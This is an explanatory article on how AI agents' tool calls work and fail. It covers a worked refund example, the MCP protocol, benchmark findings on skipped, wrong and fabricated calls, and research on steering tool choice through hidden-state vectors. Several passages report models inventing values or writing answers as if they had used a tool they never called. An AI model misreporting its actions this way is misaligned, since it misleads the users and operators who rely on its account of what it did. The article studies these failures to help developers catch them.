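# How AI agents' tool calls fail, and how they are secured

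## How an agent's goal becomes a tool call

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools, read the results and continue. A tool is a function that a developer offers to the model, such as reading a file, sending an email or issuing a refund. The model cannot run the function itself because it produces only text. A tool call is a piece of that text with a fixed structure that contains the name of one tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, finds the call in the model's output, checks it, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model determines when to request one.

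When an agent refunds a customer, a model writes a request and a program acts on it. Either step can go wrong even when the other is done correctly.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, traces the design to research published in 2023. Toolformer showed that a language model could learn, largely without human labelling, when and how to call outside programs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists these as a calculator, a question-answering system, two search engines, a translator and a calendar. ReAct had the model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result, and most agents still use that loop. OpenAI introduced "function calling", its name for tool calls, on 13 June 2023, according to an earlier edition of its developer guide, *Function calling*. The Agentic AI Foundation dates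 Anthropic's introduction of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that applications use to connect models to tools on separate servers, to 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### One refund from start to finish

For example, a shop's support agent might have four tools: get_order looks up an order, refund_order returns money, cancel_order stops an order that has not shipped yet, and send_email writes to the customer. A customer writes, "The lamp in order A-1042 arrived broken. Please refund it." The lamp cost €38. The same order contains a €45 kettle that has nothing wrong with it.

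The model knows each tool only from its definition, which consists of a name, a description and a parameter schema, the machine-readable list of the tool's inputs with their types and allowed values. In MCP's format, which uses the plain-text notation JSON, the definition of the refund tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund an order to the original payment method.",
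  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount in euros. If omitted, the full order total."
      },
      "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "other"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "reason"]
  }
}
```

The model doesn't see the code behind a tool's definition. Anthropic notes that Claude receives the schema and, after the call, the result. If the shop's refund function also closes the order and stops a replacement from shipping, and the description omits this, the model has no way to find out before it calls the function.

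Tool definitions reach the model as part of its context, the text it gets as input. OpenAI's current *Function calling* guide explains that the company's servers insert the definitions into the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on. The definitions take up room in the context, and the developer pays for them like any other input. Anthropic's servers similarly build one system prompt from formatting instructions, the tool definitions and any instructions from the developer, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. OpenAI (2025) published the exact format for its gpt-oss models, which other people can run on their own machines. Software translates each schema into something close to the programming language TypeScript and turns the descriptions into comment lines above the fields.

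The refund then runs as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the system prompt with the shop's standing instructions, the four definitions and the customer's message.
2. The model writes a call to get_order with the order number A-1042, and stops.
3. The harness parses the call, checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema, and queries the order database. It adds the answer to the conversation as text: one lamp, €38; one kettle, €45; delivered.
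4. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model again, now with the call and its result at the end.
5. The model writes a call to refund_order. The harness checks and runs it, the payment system confirms, and the confirmation goes into the conversation too.
6. The model calls send_email, gets another confirmation, and writes a closing reply that contains no call. The loop ends.

The call in step 5 is short:

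```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 38.00, "reason": "damaged" }
}
```

The model writes these lines as it writes any other text, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the part of the call already written, so after "refund_order" the model writes arguments for a refund. In the gpt-oss format, the model first writes an addressee (the function's name), then the JSON, and then a special marker that means a tool should run. The software stops generating when it reaches this marker. The customer's money has not moved at that point, and if the harness discarded the text, no refund would be made.

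Real systems vary this pattern. One response can contain several calls, each with an identifier that lets the harness match it to its result, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes. For some tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the code on its own machines and sends the developer's application the finished answer. The model can also write a small program that makes the calls. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, such a program collects the travel expenses of 20 employees, more than 2,000 line items, and returns to the model only the names of those who overspent. This saves a great deal of context, and it means the model never reads most of the results of its calls.

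### Six points of failure

A call can go wrong at six points between the customer's message and the closing email.

| Point | What has to happen | How it could fail with order A-1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | The model requests an action, asks a question or simply answers | The model tells the customer that the refund is on its way and has called nothing |
| Choosing the tool | The model names the tool that fits | It calls cancel_order for an order that has already arrived |
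| Filling in arguments | The model writes the inputs | It leaves out the amount, and the shop refunds €83 |
| Authorising | Software or a person settles whether this agent may do this for this customer | The order belongs to somebody else, and nothing in the system checks |
| Executing | The harness runs the function once and completely | The payment goes through but the reply gets lost, the harness tries again, and the customer receives €76 |
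| Reading the result | The model draws the right conclusion from what came back | The result reads "pending review", and the email promises the money by tomorrow |

The model decides whether to call a tool, chooses one, fills in its arguments and reads the result. Conventional software mostly handles authorising and executing the call. Engineers have decades of practice with such software, but an agent is a new kind of caller. An ordinary program calls a function the same way every time. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* observes that an agent given the same question about the weather might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask which city the user means.

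Two published lists of tool-use errors leave out correct calls that the agent had no right to make. Anthropic's engineers list wrong tools, wrong parameters, too few calls and misread responses. ToolScan, one of the benchmarks that Albayaydh and colleagues review, sorts errors into seven types: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, badly formatted output, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. The lists probably omit unauthorized calls because the people who wrote them study the model's output, and the output alone doesn't determine whether a call is permitted. Albayaydh and colleagues put safety and security failures in a separate group.

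Some mistakes in a tool call produce an error, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) classes as one of two kinds. If the model requests a tool that does not exist, or structures its request incorrectly, the server returns a protocol error. If the request is well formed but the tool rejects it, for example because a date is in the past or a business rule forbids the action, the server returns an execution error. The specification recommends passing execution errors on to the model, which can use their text to correct the request and try again.

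The €83 refund triggers neither kind of error. The tool exists, the schema allows the amount to be missing, the order is real and the payment system has the money, so every mechanical check passes and the model receives a confirmation. Finding the mistake requires comparing the call with what the customer wanted.

### What the request leaves out

The model's only information about what the customer wanted is the text of the system prompt, the customer's message and the results of earlier calls. A human clerk in the same shop would also know many things that nobody wrote down, for example that the manager dislikes refunds above €50 without a photo, or that customers who complain about one item usually want to keep the rest.

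For example, "it" in "Please refund it" could mean the lamp or the order. Most readers will take it to mean the lamp, and so will a good model, but the tool's default is to refund the order. The customer also hasn't said whether a replacement would do or whether the shop should refund the postage too, and the shop's instructions may not cover either question. The model can ask, or it can assume whatever seems most plausible.

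When an instruction lacks a required value, models often make up a plausible one instead of asking for it. Albayaydh and colleagues report this tendency on NoisyToolBench, a test built on ambiguous instructions from real users. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns developers that if a user asks only "What's the weather?", the model may call the weather tool for New York, in degrees Fahrenheit. It adds that Opus models are much more likely to notice the missing value and ask, while Sonnet models might ask but might also infer something reasonable. A wrong city in a weather lookup means the user has to ask again, but the same kind of guess in a call to the refund tool could cause a wrong refund.

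A developer can shrink the gap by writing more down. OpenAI suggests an "intern test", which checks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the text the model gets. If they couldn't, the answers to the questions they would ask belong in the prompt. A schema can require that an order number be a string, but, as Anthropic points out, it can't express when to use an optional field or which combinations of fields make sense, so the developer has to put that information in descriptions or worked examples.

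The other remedy is to remove the need to guess. If the customer opened the chat from the page for order A-1042, the shop's software already has the order number. OpenAI advises removing the parameter from the tool and having the software supply the number, so the model cannot get it wrong.

### How training fills the gaps

Training determines much of which tool calls a model is likely to write, including their format. OpenAI warns that its gpt-oss models do not work correctly with any format other than the one they were trained on. Anthropic publishes ready-made tool definitions for common jobs such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly those definitions. The company states that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a developer's own equivalents and recovers better from errors, but gives no figure for the difference.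 The shop's refund_order tool is home-made, so it would not have this advantage. The model's training probably included many refund functions but may not have included this one, so where the tool's description lacks detail, the model has to rely on its resemblance to the others. If most of those refunded whole orders, they are a poor guide to refunding only the broken lamp.

Training also affects whether a model calls a tool at all. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to use tools while reasoning, which according to OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* improved their judgement of when and how to call. Albayaydh and colleagues pass on the explanation that models invent values because they are trained to predict the next token, and in a half-written call the natural next token is a value.

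These habits can be oddly specific. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, its engineers found that the model kept needlessly adding "2025" to search queries, which skewed the results. Anthropic reports that they corrected this with a better tool description. So the text given to the model can override a habit, at least once someone has noticed it. Wording also affects whether Claude calls a tool at all. Anthropic says that a line in the system prompt such as "Use the tools to investigate before responding" makes Claude call tools more often, and that a stricter line increases this further.

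### Who writes the definition

So far the shop has written its own tools, but MCP lets it use tools that others have written. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides such a system into a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user deals with, here the shop's support system. It keeps the conversation history, coordinates the model and enforces the rules on security and consent. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client connects only to its own server. The server provides the tools, and it may be a small program on the same machine or a service that another company runs on the internet. The host and its clients are part of the harness described above, while the function itself runs on the server.

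Suppose a payment company runs the server that offers refund_order. The shop's client gets a list of tool definitions from the server, and the host places them in the model's context. When the model writes a call, the client forwards the tool's name and arguments to the server, and the result comes back by the same route.

The payment company's developers wrote the description, and its main reader is the shop's model. The customer will never see it, and the shop's staff may not have read it. The specification recommends that applications show people which tools the model can use and always let a person refuse a call, but it leaves the interface design to each application. The description influences what the model does, and although an outside company wrote it, it sits in the same context as the shop's own instructions.

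The current version of the MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026, and its maintainers plan to release the next on 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). The July version removed sessions from the protocol, so every request now stands alone. A server that needs to connect one call with the next gives the model an identifier, which the model has to copy correctly into its later calls as an extra argument. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that this works better than state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the identifier.

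The same version lets a server answer a call with a question. The payment company's server could ask whether to refund €38 or €83, and the client would put the question to the customer and send the call again with the answer. Somebody has to build that question in, though, because the server has little information of its own. MCP's designers deliberately keep the full conversation with the host, so that a server receives only what it needs. The payment company receives an order number, a reason and perhaps an amount. Its server can refuse a refund larger than the order total, but it has no record of the customer's sentence about the lamp.

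## How often tool use fails, and at which step

Researchers measure tool use by giving agents tasks with known answers and counting the failures. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, one of the most cited of these tests, checks whether a model picks the right function and writes a valid call to it. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, leading models do comparatively well on it when they only have to respond to one message, but much worse when they have to keep track of several turns, plan a long series of calls or decide whether to call a function at all.

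Even for a small refund, the shop's agent has to decide that the customer's message calls for a lookup, copy the lamp's price from one result into the next call, and then reply to the customer.

### Tasks that need several tools

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 real MCP servers, including search engines, databases, GitHub and Slack. The servers offered 220 tools in total. For each task, the model was given 6 to 37 tools and needed 2 to 8 of them. The rest were distractors that resembled the useful tools, and the request never named a server or a tool.

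In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising and the start date and region of their company's campaign with the highest engagement. The model has to search an archive of papers, find the right database in the note-keeping service Notion, and query it. Nine other tools are also available. Scale AI, the company that runs the test, published two attempts at this task. GLM 4.5 found the paper, but then looked for the campaigns in a different data store, which was about construction companies, and told the user it couldn't find any campaign data. GPT-5 queried the right database and reported all three campaigns that tied for first place.

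Bandi and colleagues broke each correct answer into separate facts, 4.7 on average. An AI judge compared the model's final answer with each fact and gave half marks when the answer got a fact partly right. A model passed the task if it scored at least 75%. In May 2026 the best model, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks, and the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 40.2%. With a pass mark of 90%, Muse Spark passed 71.2%.

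Newer models do better. On 25 October 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%, each with a margin of error of about two points. It did not yet include OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4 models.

Scores from before April 2026 are not directly comparable with later ones. Scale AI reported 44.5% for GPT-5 when it launched the test in 2025, and later 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 the company upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 calls. The same Claude Opus 4.5 model then scored 69.8%, 7.5 points higher than before.

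The score also depends only on the final answer. An agent that changed the wrong record but gave the correct answer would still pass, so these figures are weak evidence about side effects.

### Where the failures happen

The 20 models failed about 6,900 times in total. An AI judge assigned each failure one main cause from a list of eleven, after reading the whole run, an expert's solution and the facts that the answer had missed. Four of the causes concern the tool call itself. Bandi and colleagues call the other seven "cognitive" because the fault lies in how the model understood the task or used what it had found.

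| Main cause | Share of failures | What it could look like with order A-1042 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool call** | **36.7%** | |
| No tool use | 10.5% | The model answers without looking up the order |
| Failed error recovery | 10.3% | It repeats a rejected refund call unchanged, then gives up |
| Wrong tool | 9.0% | It calls cancel_order for a delivered order |
| Malformed parameters | 6.9% | It omits the order number or gets it wrong |
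| **Cognitive** | **63.3%** | |
| Stopping early | 18.7% | It refunds the lamp and never writes to the customer |
| Misunderstanding the task | 15.1% | It reports the delivery date when the customer wanted money back |
| Combining results wrongly | 12.0% | It quotes the sum of both items as the price of the lamp |
| Misreading a result | 7.6% | It reads the kettle's price as the lamp's |
| Inventing a fact | 4.1% | It promises the money by Tuesday, a date that no tool returned |
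| Faulty logic | 4.1% | It has the right dates but applies the return deadline backwards |
| Ignoring a condition | 1.7% | It refunds both items though the customer named one |

These shares are rougher than the pass rates. The judge had to pick one main cause even when several applied, and Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's solution may have influenced the judge's choice. The pass rates also vary by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on which of three AI judges does the scoring.

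Still, the gap between 63.3% and 36.7% is wide, and it fits how the models differ. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 41.4% and 36.3% of their failed runs. In those runs, they understood the request and started well, but answered with part of the evidence missing. Their successors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rarely do this (3.6% and 3.8%). More of their failures come from combining the results wrongly (19.8% and 25.0%).

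Bandi and colleagues conclude that tool-related failures shrink predictably as models get more capable. That holds between the top and bottom of their ranking, but not for the upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Both newer models passed more tasks overall but more often failed to make a needed tool call. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of its failed runs that lacked a needed call gives about 9 of the 1,000 tasks for GPT-5.4 and about 32 for GPT-5.5, compared with about 10 for Opus 4.6 and about 19 for Opus 4.7.

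A test with a different method also finds many failures after the tool calls have succeeded. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on simulated business systems, where each job starts from a broken request, such as one with an expired login. Fixed rules check separately whether the agent left the system in the right state and whether it then reported the right values. The longest jobs chain 20 subtasks together. Excluding the chains that no model passed, 77% of the failed runs had reached the correct state and failed only on the report. Some of these failures are due to strict marking, since a run fails if the agent puts the right number in a sentence instead of the required field. But another program reading the report may well need the number in that field.

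### Skipped, needless and ignored calls

OpenAI's o3 Pro had the most lopsided failures in MCP-Atlas, calling no tool in 40.1% of its failed runs, although the tasks are impossible without outside information. It failed more than half of the tasks, so this was about 22% of all its runs. The model is strong in mathematics and programming, and Bandi and colleagues suspect that its default behaviour doesn't suit tasks that depend on outside evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did so less often, in 25.7% and 22.9% of their failed runs, respectively. Scale AI tested every model without a system prompt to shape its behaviour, so a developer who uses one to ask for tool use might see fewer skipped calls.

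*ToolFailBench* (Soni, July 2026) isolates this decision. The benchmark has 1,000 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model has probably memorised. For example, the tool might return $247.83 for a stock that traded near $180 in the training data. If the answer contains a figure near $180, the model has not used the result. The other 250 questions ask for general knowledge, such as how a financial ratio works, and need no tool, though the tools are still available.

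A set of fixed rules and two AI judges vote on a label for each answer. The table gives the labels with the scores of the best model, xAI's Grok-4.3, and of Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model from Meta.

| Label | Meaning | Grok-4.3 | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean use | The model calls the expected tool and uses the data it returns | 86.33% | 62.58% |
| Tool-Skip | It makes no valid call | 11.80% | 24.23% |
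| Result-Ignore | It calls the tool but does not use the returned data | 1.74% | 11.17% |
| Output-Fabrication | It calls the tool but adds invented details | 0.13% | 2.02% |
| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | It calls a tool for a question that needs none | 0.81% | 77.73% |

The first four labels cover the 750 questions that need a tool, and the last covers the 250 that don't. On the 750, skipping is the most common failure for 18 of the 19 ranked models. Some of these skips may be calls to the wrong tool, because both AI judges are instructed to apply the skipping label whenever the expected tool is missing from the calls.

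Llama-3.1-70B also makes the opposite mistake, calling a tool for more than three quarters of the questions that need none. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B does so for 98.39% of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size as the larger Llama model, never made a needless call. Soni attributes the difference to how each family of models learned to use tools. A needless stock quote causes a moment's delay, but in the shop, such a model might call refund_order when a customer only asks how refunds work.

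Ignored results look rare in this test, but the conditions favour the models. The system prompt for the finance questions says its most important rule is that the tool's value is the truth and the model must never replace it with a remembered one. A shop's system prompt probably has no such instruction. Even with this instruction, the median model ignored results in 12.24% of the finance questions, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity, according to the fixed rules, which mistake some faithful paraphrases for errors. Soni attributes the gap to stock prices and market values competing with plausible figures in the model's memory.

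Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking made no valid tool calls, but some of their answers named a tool and gave a plausible value for its result. For one model, the software that reads its output may have missed real calls. The other, glm-4-9b, wrote the answer as if it had used the tool.

All of Soni's tasks are single-turn, so the model gets one question and one chance to call tools, then must answer with the tools switched off. It can't fail by abandoning a long sequence halfway or by not recovering from a tool error, which explains why skipped calls make up 86% of Grok-4.3's failures in Soni's tests but "no tool use" makes up only 10.5% of the failures in MCP-Atlas.

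### How errors add up over a long task

If a task has N steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. At 98% per step, the three calls in the refund all succeed 94% of the time, but fifty steps all succeed only 36% of the time. The chance of a flawless run falls below one half at step 35. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts that point at 69 steps when each step succeeds 99% of the time.

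Agents also repair some of their mistakes. If q is the chance of an error at each step and the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the formula becomes (1 − q(1 − r))^N. With q = 2% and r = 80%, only 0.4% of steps leave a lasting error, and 50 steps succeed 82% of the time (0.996^50 ≈ 0.82). The chance of success now falls to one half at about 173 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a more detailed model, in which an error first contaminates a run and may later cause it to fail. In that model too, whether a long run avoids failure depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs errors.

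An agent can only repair mistakes it notices. The wrong €83 refund produced no error, so nothing prompts the agent to check it. Even if the agent does notice, the shop may not be able to get the money back.

The formula wrongly assumes that steps are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites SWE-agent, an early coding agent. When it ran on GPT-4, its edits to a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed. Part of this drop may be because difficult edits fail first and keep failing, but either way, failures come in clusters. The success rate per step can also fall as the conversation gets longer. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which web agents solved 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks when they were placed in a longer history, even though the model still had all the relevant information.

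Other kinds of dependence help the agent. Wan and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the individual subtasks in their 20-part chains and found that the models' actual success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product. The test's design explains some of this gap. Only some subtasks depend on earlier ones, and successful runs of the 20-part chains typically needed just 14 calls, so the product includes work that an efficient agent could skip. Models still failed more often on longer chains, passing 93% of single subtasks and 74% of the 20-part chains, again excluding the chains that no model solved.

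*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a related model to tasks ranked by how long they take a human. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The essay calls its evidence only suggestive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed as a law. It finds that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

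Developers can use the per-step arithmetic for rough planning, such as deciding whether to split a job of 50 calls, but it doesn't reliably predict where a particular run will break. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 1,794 runs of coding agents in which errors typically entered early and showed symptoms late, so the step where a run visibly fails is often not the step that caused the failure.

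### Succeeding every time

A pass rate may not show how consistent an agent is. If a shop's agent handles 75% of refunds correctly, it may get the same three quarters of cases right every day, or it may get each case right three times out of four. In the first situation the shop can send the difficult cases to a person, but in the second it can't tell which cases the agent will get wrong.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure for this. The agent serves a customer played by a second language model. It has tools for the shop's or airline's database and must follow a written policy. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but will choose whichever saves the most money if only one is possible. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent told the customer the required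 figures. Unlike MCP-Atlas, this check catches a wrong refund. But Yao and colleagues note that an agent can still pass after making a return without the confirmation that the policy requires.

Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are:

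```
pass^k = average over tasks of  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of  C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For example, suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts. Of the 28 possible pairs of attempts, 15 consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 96%. A high pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the best one, but a shop whose agent issues refunds needs a high pass^k, because every refund takes effect.

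In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task on all eight of eight attempts, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance, pass^8 would be about 2%. So GPT-4o must have completed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

Newer models succeed more often, but they still solve many more tasks at least once than they solve every time. *E-Bench* (July 2026), which tests whether agents can make exact changes in realistic software products, ran every task three times. Moonshot's Kimi K3 succeeded in 73.8% of single attempts. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once and 58.8% all three times. GPT-5.5 solved 83.0% at least once and 57.6% all three times. In results published by Wan and colleagues in August 2026, the scores of the 19 models were within seven points of each other when only the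 best of five attempts counted, but up to 44 points apart when all five had to succeed.

Scores on the original kind of τ-bench task have since risen. Sierra, the company behind the test, corrected faulty tasks in its 2026 version, *𝜏³-Bench*, and text agents that reason before acting score about 85% on the corrected tasks. The new version also adds tasks at a bank, where the agent has to search 698 internal documents for itself. To handle a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the bank tasks, and only 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed. By August 2026, the best score without being given the documents had reached about 37%, according to Sierra.

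## Choosing among tools

In MCP-Atlas, where each task offered 6 to 37 tools, choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of 9.0% of the failures. Many real agents have far more tools, and some of their actions are hard to undo. The shop's agent, for example, could do harm by calling cancel_order instead of refund_order. The two are easy to confuse because both take an order number and are plausible responses to an unhappy customer.

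### Three kinds of wrong choice

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong choices by how the chosen tool relates to the right one.

| Error | Example with order A-1042 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a tool name | The model calls process_refund, which the shop doesn't have | The call fails with an error, and the model can try again |
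| Confusing two similar tools | It calls cancel_order | The call is valid, so it goes through unless the tool itself rejects delivered orders |
| Misreading the request | It calls send_email to apologise | The email goes out, and the customer gets no money |

Lee and colleagues suspected that small models invent tool names because they default to names common in their training data. To test this, they renamed the tools. They showed the model each tool's description, had it suggest 32 names, and kept the one with the most near-identical variants among the others. A tool called Figlet, which converts text into ASCII fonts, became ascii_converter.

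After the renaming, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B invented 80% fewer tool names on MetaTool, a test with 199 tools. It also confused similar tools 24% less often and chose unrelated ones 18.8% less often. The effect was weaker in the longer customer-service tasks of τ-bench, where the same model's invented names fell only from 115 to 98. Larger models mostly gained less, probably because they invent fewer names to begin with.

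A harness can also rule out invented names through constrained generation, which lets the model write only tokens that continue a name on the list. On RoTBench, a test with 568 tools, this raised the share of correct choices by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5% to 78.1%, but results on MetaTool were mixed. The constraint guarantees only that the tool exists. A model that would have written the invented name reverse_order and received a harmless error now has to write a real name, which might be cancel_order.

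### Looking for the choice inside the model

The harness can identify the tool the model has chosen only when the model writes the tool's name. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the choice earlier, in the model's hidden state, the list of thousands of numbers that a model computes at each token and uses to predict the next one.

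Their method needs two or three example requests for each tool. For refund_order, one example might be "My vase came in pieces and I want my money back." The researchers record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, and average these states over the examples. The average is the tool's vector. To find out which tool a new request needs, they compare its hidden state h with each tool vector v by cosine similarity:

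```
cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)
```

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The tool with the highest similarity is the prediction.

The same vectors can change the choice. Subtracting one tool's vector from another's gives a direction that leads from the first tool to the second. To push the model from a refund to a cancellation, one would add a multiple of this difference to the hidden state before the model starts to write:

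```
h ← h + α (v_cancel − v_refund)
```

Wu and colleagues mostly used α = 0.7. They tested eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on a made-up list of 15 tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target. The edit made the models write the target's name in 56% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% without the edit. Random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 of the 210 pairs.

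Many of the misses occur because the edit in this test, which acts on the model's last layer, affects only the first token of the answer. Four of the tools had names starting with "get", so a model pushed from get_weather towards get_news wrote "get", as it would have done anyway, and then finished the name with "weather". This limits the method to 165 of the 210 pairs, and the three best models reached 161 to 163 of them. On real tools from the τ-bench and ToolBench benchmarks, the edit switched 31% to 53% of calls when the researchers reworded the requests.

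At the last layer, the edit may do little more than raise the score of the target's first token. Wu and colleagues therefore compared it at each layer with a direction that only raises that score. In the middle layers of all three models they examined, the difference between tool vectors switched more calls than that direction did. This suggests that part of the choice exists before the model picks a word.

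Predicting the tool from the model's hidden state is less impressive than changing which tool the model picks. A sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector, identified the needed tool about as well from the user's request alone. A correct prediction from the hidden state may therefore reflect only the topic of the request rather than the model's decision.

Developers would most like to use the vectors as a warning. If a request is almost equally close to the vectors for refund_order and cancel_order, the model may be about to confuse them, and the harness could ask a person. Wu and colleagues measured how well this gap in closeness separates wrong calls from right ones using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call is rated riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On questions from the Berkeley Function-Calling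 Leaderboard, the gap reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on three models.

That figure overstates how well the method works. Each model made only 10 to 19 errors in roughly 500 calls, and nearly all of them occurred with tool lists in which at least two tools had example requests. Predicting errors from the type of list alone gives an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the gap scored 0.51 to 0.63, not much better than guessing. When the researchers switched the calls with the smallest gaps to the tool that the vectors suggested, accuracy fell for every model.

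A simpler method worked better. Computing the probability the model assigns to each candidate tool's full name and comparing the top two gave 0.84 to 0.89, though this takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt. Developers who access a model through a company's servers usually can't read its hidden states anyway.

### Choosing between tools that do the same job

Suppose the shop connects both the payment company's server and an order-management system, and each offers a refund tool. The model has only the tools' definitions to help it choose. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested which parts of a definition affect the choice. Such overlap is common. Among the MCP tool records examined in the paper, 169 tools named send_email had 78 different sets of parameters.

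The researchers gave five models the same requests along with two, three or five tools that could all do the job. The tools differed in one respect at a time, which was the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameter schema. There were five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order, with 50 requests each. The researchers rotated the order of the tools and estimated the effects with a conditional logit model:

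```
Pr(tool i) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j + γ_j)
```

Here x_i is 1 if tool i has the feature under test, such as a field named "to", and 0 if it doesn't. β is the strength of the model's preference for that feature, and γ_i is the advantage of being listed in position i rather than last. The probability that the model chooses a tool is that tool's exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the available tools. Because the researchers fit β and γ together, a preference for the first tool listed isn't mistaken for a preference for a field name.

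A feature with coefficient β multiplies the odds that an agent chooses a tool over an otherwise equal rival by e^β. Among the clear effects with three tools, the median size of β was 1.48 for server names (odds of about 4 to 1) and 3.82 for schemas (about 46 to 1). Tool names rarely had a clear effect.

When two email tools were identical except that one called its address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose the renamed tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When the new name was "receiver", they chose it in 35% to 51%, even though none of the requests contained that word. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" looks like a field for an internal identifier, while the request supplied an email address. Adding the same description to the corresponding fields of both tools almost removed the preference for "to", and the models then chose that tool in 50% to 60% of trials.

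Models also preferred tools with separate fields to tools that took everything in one object. When reporting a software bug, they chose separate fields in at least 93.3% of trials. When a request gave a code repository and its owner as a single path instead of naming them separately, every model's preference for two separate fields weakened, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to preferring the tool with one field. The models seem to account for whether the information they have will fit into the tool.

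#### The first tool on the list

Models usually pick the tool listed first when little else distinguishes the tools. When the task was to place an order and the two tools differed only in tool name or server name, all five models picked the first tool in 92% to 100% of trials. A developer who tests an agent with the tools in one fixed sequence could easily mistake this for a preference for a particular tool.

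A request that needs a feature only one tool has can override a model's preference for the tool listed first. Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an optional field for copying people in. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose the first tool in 81% to 100% of trials. When it did, all five models chose the tool with the field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

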